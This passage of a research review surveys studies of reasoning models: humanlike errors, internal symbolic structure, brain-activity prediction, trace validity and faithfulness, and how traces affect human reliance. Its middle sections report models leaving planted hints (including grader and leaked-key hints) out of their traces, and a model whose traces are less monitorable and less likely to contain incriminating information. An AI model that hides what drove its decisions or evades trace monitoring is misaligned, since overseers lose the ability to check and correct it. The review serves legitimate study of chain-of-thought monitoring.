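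Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The paper sometimes calls them neurons. They wanted to distinguish heads that respond to a question's content, such as whether it mentions a painting or a vase, from heads that respond to its abstract structure, such as whether something is north or south of Ali.

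They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed a detail that should not affect the answer, and three changed a relation that should. They ran the model on a variant, copied one head's activity into a run on the original question, and measured the change in

*D* = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

The scores are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and a *D* of 2 means the right answer is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Suppose *D* is 2 on the painting question. If copying a head's activity from the vase variant lowers *D* to 0.5, and copying it from the "south of" variant lowers it only to 1.9, the head is sensitive to content. The researchers averaged these effects over all the questions, using an estimate that needs less computation so that they could cover 15 open models.

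Next they disabled heads by setting their output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive or the most structure-sensitive. In Gemma 4 12B, disabling content-sensitive heads left the correlation with human accuracy about 0.20 lower than disabling the same number of structure-sensitive heads did. The average difference across the 15 models was 0.14. Disabling random heads also reduced the correlation less than disabling content-sensitive ones did.

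Disabling content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so this experiment may have damaged the models generally rather than removing something especially human. These heads tend to be in early layers, which every later layer builds on. Disabling random heads doesn't rule out this explanation, because those heads came from anywhere in the model. A second result avoids this problem because it didn't involve disabling any heads. The activity of content-sensitive heads was a better predictor of which questions people would get wrong than the activity of structure-sensitive heads.

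Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They use "pattern matching" to mean responding to the whole situation, including details an abstract rule would ignore. They don't claim that either lacks abstract knowledge, and they found attention heads in the models that respond to structure.

The conclusion about models rests on experiments inside them, but nobody tested human neurons. The conclusion about people is inferred from their errors, which are consistent, depend on content, and match those of models whose own errors depend on content-sensitive heads. This makes pattern matching in people plausible, but the objection about birds and cars still applies, since different mechanisms can produce similar performance.

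### The more accurate models were less like people

DeepSeek-R1 chose the intended answer 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people. Gemma 4 12B chose it only 61% of the time, yet its answers matched people's more closely than those of the other two models. Someone who picked a model for these questions by its resemblance to people would therefore have picked Gemma, which was wrong about four times as often as DeepSeek-R1.

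This is partly because a model that gets one question in ten wrong can't share most of the mistakes of people who get three in ten wrong. But the same is true of any decision that people often get wrong, because a model can match their answers closely only by being wrong too.

Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the open models, was about as accurate as people and also among the closest matches to them, so the least humanlike model is not always the best. Models below human accuracy may well become more accurate as they become more like people. Above that level, a model can improve only by avoiding mistakes that people make.

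DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in that it wrote longer traces for questions that more people got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for question type. But its answers differed from people's answers, so a humanlike pattern of effort is a poor guide to whether a model will repeat human errors.

The results also do not show that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better by using abstract rules. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the heads of either model. They suspect that, through better training, these models learned which patterns suit a task. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so someone with enough computing power could run the same experiment on it.

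### Symbolic structure in a reasoning model

A model can both match patterns and manipulate symbols. Traditional theories describe thought as operations on symbols in structured arrangements, as in algebra or grammar. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some of the strongest evidence for this view is how people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. A neural network has no built-in symbols. It represents a sentence as vectors, which are lists of numbers.

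In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), Tom McCoy at Yale University and three colleagues investigated how such vectors could represent structure. If a network simply added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. The researchers tested whether networks avoid this by combining each word, called a filler, with its position in the structure, called a role.

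In a tiny example, let "cats" be 2 and "dogs" be 3, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives:

- cats chase dogs: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)
- dogs chase cats: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2)

The verb is the same in both, so the example leaves it out. Real fillers are vectors too, and the general formula is

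*E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is a filler, *r*ᵢ is its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in *f*ᵢ by every number in *r*ᵢ. *W* stretches and rotates the total and *b* shifts it, so someone reading the numbers can't see the structure.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B as it worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three grammar exercises. They then replaced the model's representation of each question with the formula's output. On every task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal level.

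They also edited single parts of the structure. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the numbers for "polite" describing the object and added those for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98% of the time. Success averaged 90% across 31 types of edit.

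These edits are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the model uses the structure to produce its answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, likewise traced abstract reasoning to three successive computations inside models. But McCoy and colleagues chose which roles to look for, and their tasks followed fixed templates. They interpret the failed edits as evidence that the network is only approximately symbolic.

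These findings are consistent with the soup experiment. A model can represent the soup as being on the table, in the right role, and still choose "warmer" because soup and stoves often go together. Researchers do not know whether people represent structure with the same kind of formula. McCoy and colleagues say their results don't support strong claims about the brain without evidence from brain recordings.

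### Who did what to whom

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki compared how models and people represent sentence structure in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (eLife, October 2026). They scanned the brains of 30 people reading 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words to describe different events, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

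The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the two sentences were according to each model. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The results below are for the 918 pairs with many words in common.

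| Method of comparing sentences | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Five language models' sentence vectors | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Word vectors sorted by role (who acted, on what, where) | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate similarity | not tested | 0.84 |

The language models produced vectors that were too similar for sentences with swapped roles. Sorting the words by role matched the brain better, though still weakly. None of the models was a reasoning model. The five in the table turn a sentence into a single vector, and the researchers separately examined Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model.

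GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than any other method's, so a model can judge meaning much as people do even if its internal vectors look unlike brain activity. In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest how this can happen. In four language models, the overall representation of a sentence did not reflect who did what to whom, but some attention heads captured it well. A model could use this information when a question requires it, even if the information has little weight in the overall vector.

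People's ratings also had almost no correlation with the brain measure. The raters and the people in the scanner were different groups doing different tasks, which may partly explain this. But if human judgements of meaning don't match these brain patterns, a model's failure to match them is little evidence that it misunderstands the sentences.

### Brain activity while people learn games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models using recordings of 32 people learning simple video games. Nobody told the players the rules, and the objects were unlabelled coloured shapes, so players had to discover what each object did. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families played the same games from text descriptions that gave the same information.

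The models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. On a scale where 0 means the same spread of results as people, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, while two game-playing systems trained by trial and error scored above 3. The models solved 11% to 65% of the levels, while people solved 75%.

The models also made less use of what they had learned. After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 moves to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one appeared in their own traces. This was common in the smaller Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

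Botos and colleagues gave the models a description of what a player was seeing at each moment, recorded the models' internal states, and used those states to predict activity throughout the player's brain. The highest correlations between predicted and measured activity were about 0.07 to 0.10, in visual areas, whereas those for the trial-and-error systems stayed below 0.015. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal, but fMRI is noisy, and studies of people listening to stories report similar values.

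Botos and colleagues conclude that this match reflects similar representations of the situation on the screen, not similar learning or planning. The researchers read each internal state before the model had written any reasoning or chosen a move, and they cleared its context between moments. Removing 90% of the game's history or adding hints about how such games work barely changed the match. The model that best predicted brain activity was not the one that learned most like people.

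In another analysis of the same recordings, *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did examine states during written reasoning. They found that Qwen3.5's states tended to match brain activity less well while it wrote its trace than while it gave its chosen action, a trend they say needs further study.

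Their other experiments, on models that saw the game's images, give some support to a link beyond perception. Asking these models to analyse the game or choose a move improved the match with brain activity, and the improvement was 2 to 2.5 times as large in regions involved in planning and control as in early visual areas. But a prompt about threats and goals adds information about them to the model's state, and that information could help predict activity in planning regions even if the model and the player plan quite differently.

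### Why predicting brain activity is not enough

The same difficulty affects all studies that predict brain activity from a model's states. Researchers fit a statistical formula that can use anything in those states that rises and falls with the brain signal. Suppose a chess program that examines millions of positions and a grandmaster who considers a few are following the same game. The program's memory and the grandmaster's brain both change when a piece moves, so one could help predict the other. This would show that both keep track of the board, but not that they choose moves in the same way.

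According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an influential earlier study found that GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable brain activity in one set of recordings. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and falls far short of people in using language, so a perfect score can't mean it processes language as they do. The earlier study also found that even untrained models, with random settings, predicted brain activity well. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, traced part of the untrained models' success to repeated words. A word produces similar brain activity each time it appears, and even an untrained model gives the same word similar numbers.

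Pasquiou and colleagues found that training improved the predictions, and in the game study trained models did more than six times as well as untrained ones with the same design. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained on text with similar models trained on protein sequences. The protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. A good prediction is therefore evidence that a model has learned something relevant about what the person is reading or seeing, but two systems can use the same information differently.

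To show that models and people share a computation, researchers would need evidence about the steps between the question and the answer. For example, they could work out which intermediate results a model produces while solving a problem, and in what order, then look for the same sequence in people's brains. As a start, McCoy and colleagues suggest testing whether their formula for fillers and roles also fits brain recordings.

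## Whether the written steps produce the answer

People usually read a model's trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model decides that someone qualifies for a loan. Its trace adds up the applicant's income, subtracts the debts and applies the bank's rule. The file also contains a note from the branch manager, who mentions that the applicant is a friend. A careful reader could ask about three properties of that trace:

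- *Validity*: are the sums right, and does the decision follow from them?
- *Dependence*: would the model have decided differently if the sums had been missing or different?
- *Faithfulness*: does the trace state what moved the model, including the manager's note if it made a difference?

A trace can have any of these properties without the others. The sums could be correct even if the model would have approved the loan without them. Or the decision could depend partly on the sums and partly on a note that the trace never mentions.

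If a reader checks every step of the trace and finds it valid, the decision is sound however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters more for the next applicant, because a reader who doesn't know that the note swayed the model can't predict how it will decide an application without a note.

### Checking the steps

Ordinary traces are hard to check because they are long and written in everyday language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a set of computer-generated school math problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step should use, so another program can check a trace line by line.

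In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh. All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 39 becomes 16. The solution has four steps:

1. Manatees per marsh: 18 + 3 = 21
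2. Glands per manatee: 21
3. Organs per manatee: 21 glands + 18 ilea = 39, which becomes 16
4. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

Suppose a model adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea in the third step, when it should add the number of glands. There are 21 manatees and 21 glands, so the answer is still 14, but the checker rejects the trace.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, each with a valid solution. They then tested it on longer problems.

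| Operations needed | Problems answered correctly | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checker couldn't parse 352 of the traces, and 14 more contained errors visible in the trace itself, such as using a quantity before defining it. The other 384 had errors that showed up only when the checker compared them with the problem. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted these 384 traces, which accounted for about one in six correct answers.

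The checker is stricter than a teacher, who might accept one number in place of the other in the manatee problem because the problem says they are equal. Some correct answers are also due to luck, since a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small models to the leading ones. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the model was trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. Even so, its traces became much less dependable on problems longer than those in its training data.

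Some of the traces' good qualities also came directly from the training examples. On problems with 15 operations, 99.9% of this model's traces left out every irrelevant quantity, which looks like planning. A model trained on solutions that worked out every quantity left out all the irrelevant ones in only 40% of its traces, close to the share of problems that had none to leave out (about 38%).

### Cutting and altering the trace

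An invalid trace may still help the model that wrote it. Puduppully and colleagues tested how much it helps by training more models on damaged traces and comparing the models' accuracy.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
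| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on scrambled sentences wrote them too, so none of their traces passed the check. But the model with the lightest scrambling was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces. A trace can therefore be useful to a model even when people cannot read part of it.

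Borrowed traces gave no help on the familiar problems. A model that always wrote a solution to some other problem got 82% of them right, while a model that wrote no trace got 88%. The 82% therefore doesn't show that the content of a trace hardly matters. On the longer problems, neither model did much better than always answering 0.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) altered the traces of existing reasoning models instead of training new ones. They tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models on two multiple-choice tests, one of them GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They cut each completed trace at 10%, 20% and so on, and made the model answer immediately from what remained. They also replaced the trace with other text of the same length.

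| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy compared with an empty trace (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own complete trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Most of the gain therefore came from content about the specific question. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace. This may be partly because traces often state their conclusion near the end, so the model only has to copy it.

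Removing the trace made little difference in Vankov and colleagues' experiment, but their tasks were easier. An answer seems to depend more on the trace when the problem is harder for that model.

Dependence on the written steps can also do harm. Ballon and colleagues took traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave the first 80% of each to another, usually stronger, model. On the science questions, the second model repeated the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time when it had to answer at once, and 30% to 57% of the time when it could continue reasoning. Longer reasoning made the models more confident in both wrong and right answers, so growing certainty in a trace is little help in telling them apart.

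However, a model doesn't always use what is in its trace. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted correct solutions into traces for competition mathematics problems, as if the model had written them. The models often expressed doubt about the solution and continued at length, sometimes ending with a wrong answer. This was a preliminary test on one set of problems, with small or distilled models. The inserted solutions also mostly began with "Alternatively", which may have made them look like one more idea to try.

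### Planting a hint

Cutting a trace can show that the model used what it wrote, but not what it left out. To test for omissions, researchers plant an influence themselves and see whether the trace mentions it. Here is an invented example with the wording of a real hint:

1. A researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day. The model chooses Jupiter, which is right.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that "a Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is Saturn".
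3. The model now chooses Saturn. Its answer has changed to the one in the hint, so the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. The researcher reads the second trace. If the model wrote that the professor is probably right, the trace is faithful. If it wrote that Saturn spins faster because it is less dense, and never mentioned the professor, the trace is unfaithful.

Only the influenced cases count, because a trace has no need to mention a hint that made no difference.

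This version of the test comes from a 2025 Anthropic study that used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt influenced the models in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size.

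Those figures use Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall.

| What the hint says | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
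| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method first searches for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and accepts any trace that contains one. Three other models judge the rest. In the first method, Claude judged whether the reasoning in each trace relied on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for Saturn from physics would pass the phrase search, but Claude might reject it. The choice of method changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first under the second method but seventh of the 12 with Claude as judge. Young did not have people label a sample of the traces, so it is unclear which method is more accurate.

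A faithfulness score also depends on how the hints are worded and how the responses are scored, so it isn't a property of the model alone. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's. Young suggests the figure is higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Some influenced cases may also be due to chance. If a model is close to evenly split between two answers, almost any change to the prompt could change its answer, and its trace would rightly not mention the hint. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, shifted answers to the target 186 times. If chance produced a similar number for the hint about an earlier conversation, it would account for more than a quarter of those 650 cases and make the models look less faithful than they were.

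Another result in Young's review suggests the scores could be too high. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers.

Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt told them to select one option, which leaves little reason to discuss the hint in the answer.

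### Should anyone read traces as thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that treating traces as thoughts is wishful and gives people false confidence. They accept that writing a trace makes models more accurate, but they object to reading the trace as an explanation. Kambhampati, who also co-wrote the manatee study, bases this objection on several lines of evidence.

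One reason to doubt that the written steps produce the answer is that training usually rewards correct answers without checking the steps. Experiments with mazes give another. Researchers trained models on records of a search algorithm's steps through mazes, which a program can check. Whether a model's own record was valid was only loosely related to whether its path was correct. Models trained on records from the wrong mazes did as well as, or better than, models trained on the right ones. The same researchers found that smaller models learned best from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, although people rated those traces the hardest to interpret.

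On this view, a trace may work like extra text in the prompt, making the right answer more likely whether or not it means anything to a person. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that it is unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical work until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations.

The maze result is weaker evidence about existing reasoning models than it seems, because a model trained only on swapped traces can learn to work around them. Ballon and colleagues gave swapped traces to models that had not been trained on them, and the models usually did no better than with an empty trace and sometimes did much worse. So the reasoning models they tested had learned to use the content of the traces.

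The best reply to Kambhampati's group is that models need the written steps to solve long problems. Most language models process each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much they can work out before writing something. When a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports this. On tasks that combined several steps, the model's internal states reliably indicated the final answer only in the last one or two written steps, and predictions from earlier states were close to random. On simpler tasks, early states could already contain a rough idea of the answer. The trace for a long problem is therefore unlikely to be an explanation added to an answer the model already had.

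This reply shows that the model depends on something in the text, but not that a reader will understand the text correctly. The model in the manatee study also depended on something in its scrambled traces. Kambhampati and colleagues say readers can't count on the text making sense, even if some passages do, and that trust should come from checking the solution itself. That advice works well for a proof or a program, but it is harder to follow when the answer is a judgement that nobody can check directly.

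### People misreport their reasons too

Another reply is that people are also poor at explaining themselves. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they offer a plausible reason instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

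In a study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

In both the stocking study and the hint test, researchers introduce an influence, confirm that it affects choices, and check whether the explanation mentions it. People and models can both fail this test, so an unfaithful trace doesn't show that a model lacks self-knowledge that people reliably have.

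The comparison fails because the timing differs. As Kambhampati and colleagues point out, Nisbett and Wilson's findings concern explanations given afterwards. A shopper's explanation can't have influenced a choice already made, but a model's answer comes after its trace and can depend on it. A raw trace is closer to a think-aloud protocol, so the stocking and photograph studies are a better warning about the explanation in a model's final answer. Those studies also don't show whether people are more or less faithful than models, because Young's study had no human participants.

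People's explanations come with other safeguards. Colleagues know a person's record, can ask further questions and can hold the person responsible. Where an influence is likely to go unreported, institutions often remove it, as when examiners mark papers without names. The same remedy works for a model. The bank could also run the loan file through the model twice, once with the manager's note and once without, and compare the decisions. This test doesn't work for people, because someone who has read the note can't then judge the file as if they hadn't.

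### Solving problems without writing steps

How much a trace can leave out depends on how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a test in which OpenAI's model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The tasks came from *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study of the same ability in earlier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

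That estimate relies on a large assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard ones to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This reduced the estimate for the short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. With the same assumption, the horizon for being right 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half, which is more relevant to someone thinking of relying on an instant answer.

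Astra solved 77% of competition mathematics problems but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. Such puzzles usually take a long chain of small deductions, so the low scores fit the view that long problems need written steps. But Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond without writing anything, while the models that Ballon and colleagues tested scored 31% to 42% with an empty trace. Some of Astra's score may come from having seen public test questions, but written steps that those models needed may now be optional.

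Extra text can help even when it has nothing to do with the problem. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on the competition problems rose by about 12 points. The numbers are irrelevant to the mathematics, so Astra must have used the extra tokens for computation that no reader could see. Such filler helped on only some tasks.

Every language model does some computation between one token and the next, so in that sense they all reason partly outside text. It is less clear whether OpenAI designed Astra to do much more of this. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim to a report in *The Information*, which cited one anonymous source as saying that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,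 replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that the model uses recurrence. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka treats the design as a rumour and questions whether it would hide a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information, although OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that visible reasoning is becoming less informative in leading models.

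These changes matter most for problems that a model finds easy. A model like Astra may be able to decide a loan file without writing anything, even if the same file takes a clerk ten minutes. If so, its trace could contain a page of correct sums and still omit what determined the decision.

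## How seeing a model's reasoning changes human trust

A reasoning trace that leaves out what determined a decision can mislead only people who rely on it. Researchers have therefore tested how people respond when they see a model's reasoning along with its answer, and whether the reasoning helps them tell good answers from bad ones.

### What a trust rating leaves out

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance means acting on the system's output. People rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct answers and overrule its wrong ones, so researchers need to know which answers were correct to measure appropriate reliance.

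Suppose two reviewers check the same ten yes-or-no recommendations from a model, eight of them right and two wrong:

| Reviewer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 | 6 |

Ana and Ben might both rate their trust in the model at 6 out of 7, and both agreed with it eight times out of ten. Neither measure shows that Ana caught both of the model's errors and Ben caught none.

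In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this kind of discrimination. Nearly half used a pair of measures from Max Schemmer and colleagues. People answer a question, see the model's advice and answer again. The measures include only cases where the first answer disagreed with the advice. One is how often people switch when they were wrong and the model was right. The other is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

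### A hiring decision with a fact the model lacked

In many workplaces, the person knows something that the model doesn't. A manager may have met the candidate, while the model has only the application. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Whether hiring a candidate was the right decision depended on a weighted total of these scores, with weights of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for fit.

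For the first 20 candidates, people and the model both saw only education and experience. For the next 20, people also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model couldn't see it. The researchers had set the weights so that the model would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second.

Everyone saw the model's recommendation. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of argument, and one saw three.

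| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, first phase | Agreement, second phase | Accuracy gain from knowing the fit score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

People who saw the model's reasoning followed the model more often, even when they had been told that it lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from that fact. The increase in agreement was modest, from 77.3% to about 81.5%, or less than one extra agreement in 20 candidates.

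The difference between the groups has to come from the reasoning, not from anchoring on the model's answer. Participants had to decide on each candidate before seeing the model's recommendation, and earned the same payment for a correct first decision as for a correct final one, so their first judgement couldn't start from the model's answer. All three groups then saw a recommendation, so any influence from the recommendation alone would have affected all three.

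Waiting time is also unlikely to explain the effect. The group shown no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. The extensive reasoning took longer but had much the same effect as the brief version.

People may have learned from the model's reasoning as well as being persuaded by it. The model compared each candidate with past hiring decisions, and after reading 20 of these comparisons, people may have begun to judge candidates the way the model did. They would then have agreed with the model more often without deferring to it.

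The smaller accuracy gain is also less clearly a sign of harm, because it measures the change between the two phases. Chen and colleagues report that seeing reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the model's judgments were better than people's. That higher starting point left less room for improvement, so some of the 3.2-point difference may reflect a better start rather than worse decisions later. The greater agreement helped when the model had as much information as the person and hurt when it had less.

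Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was too long for participants to read in the time available, so the researchers had a model rewrite it as a first-person narrative. The narrative gave three reasons for the decision, as if the model were working them out in the moment. The brief version contained only the first line of argument. In the published example, the reason given for not hiring the candidate is that the company once rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education. The example includes no doubts or opposing arguments. The experiment therefore tested a polished case for the recommendation, which is closer to the summaries that commercial products show than to a raw trace full of false starts.

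### Accepting right and wrong answers

To find out whether reasoning helps people notice errors, researchers need to show them plenty of wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

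The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after the answer was known.

The paper reports each group's precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Together these show how often people accepted wrong answers. When answers were shown with a trace, recall was 76.0% and precision was 57.9%. For 100 right and 100 wrong answers, that means people accepted 76 right answers and about 55 wrong ones, since 76 is 57.9% of about 131.

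The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone and 47% for arguments on both sides. People accepted right answers 61% of the time with the answer alone, 76% with the trace and 68% with both sides. The paper also prints acceptance rates directly, from slightly different counts:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Judgements that were correct |
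|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing a model's reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw a trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

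The phrase fits the one-sided argument somewhat better. That argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, though it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

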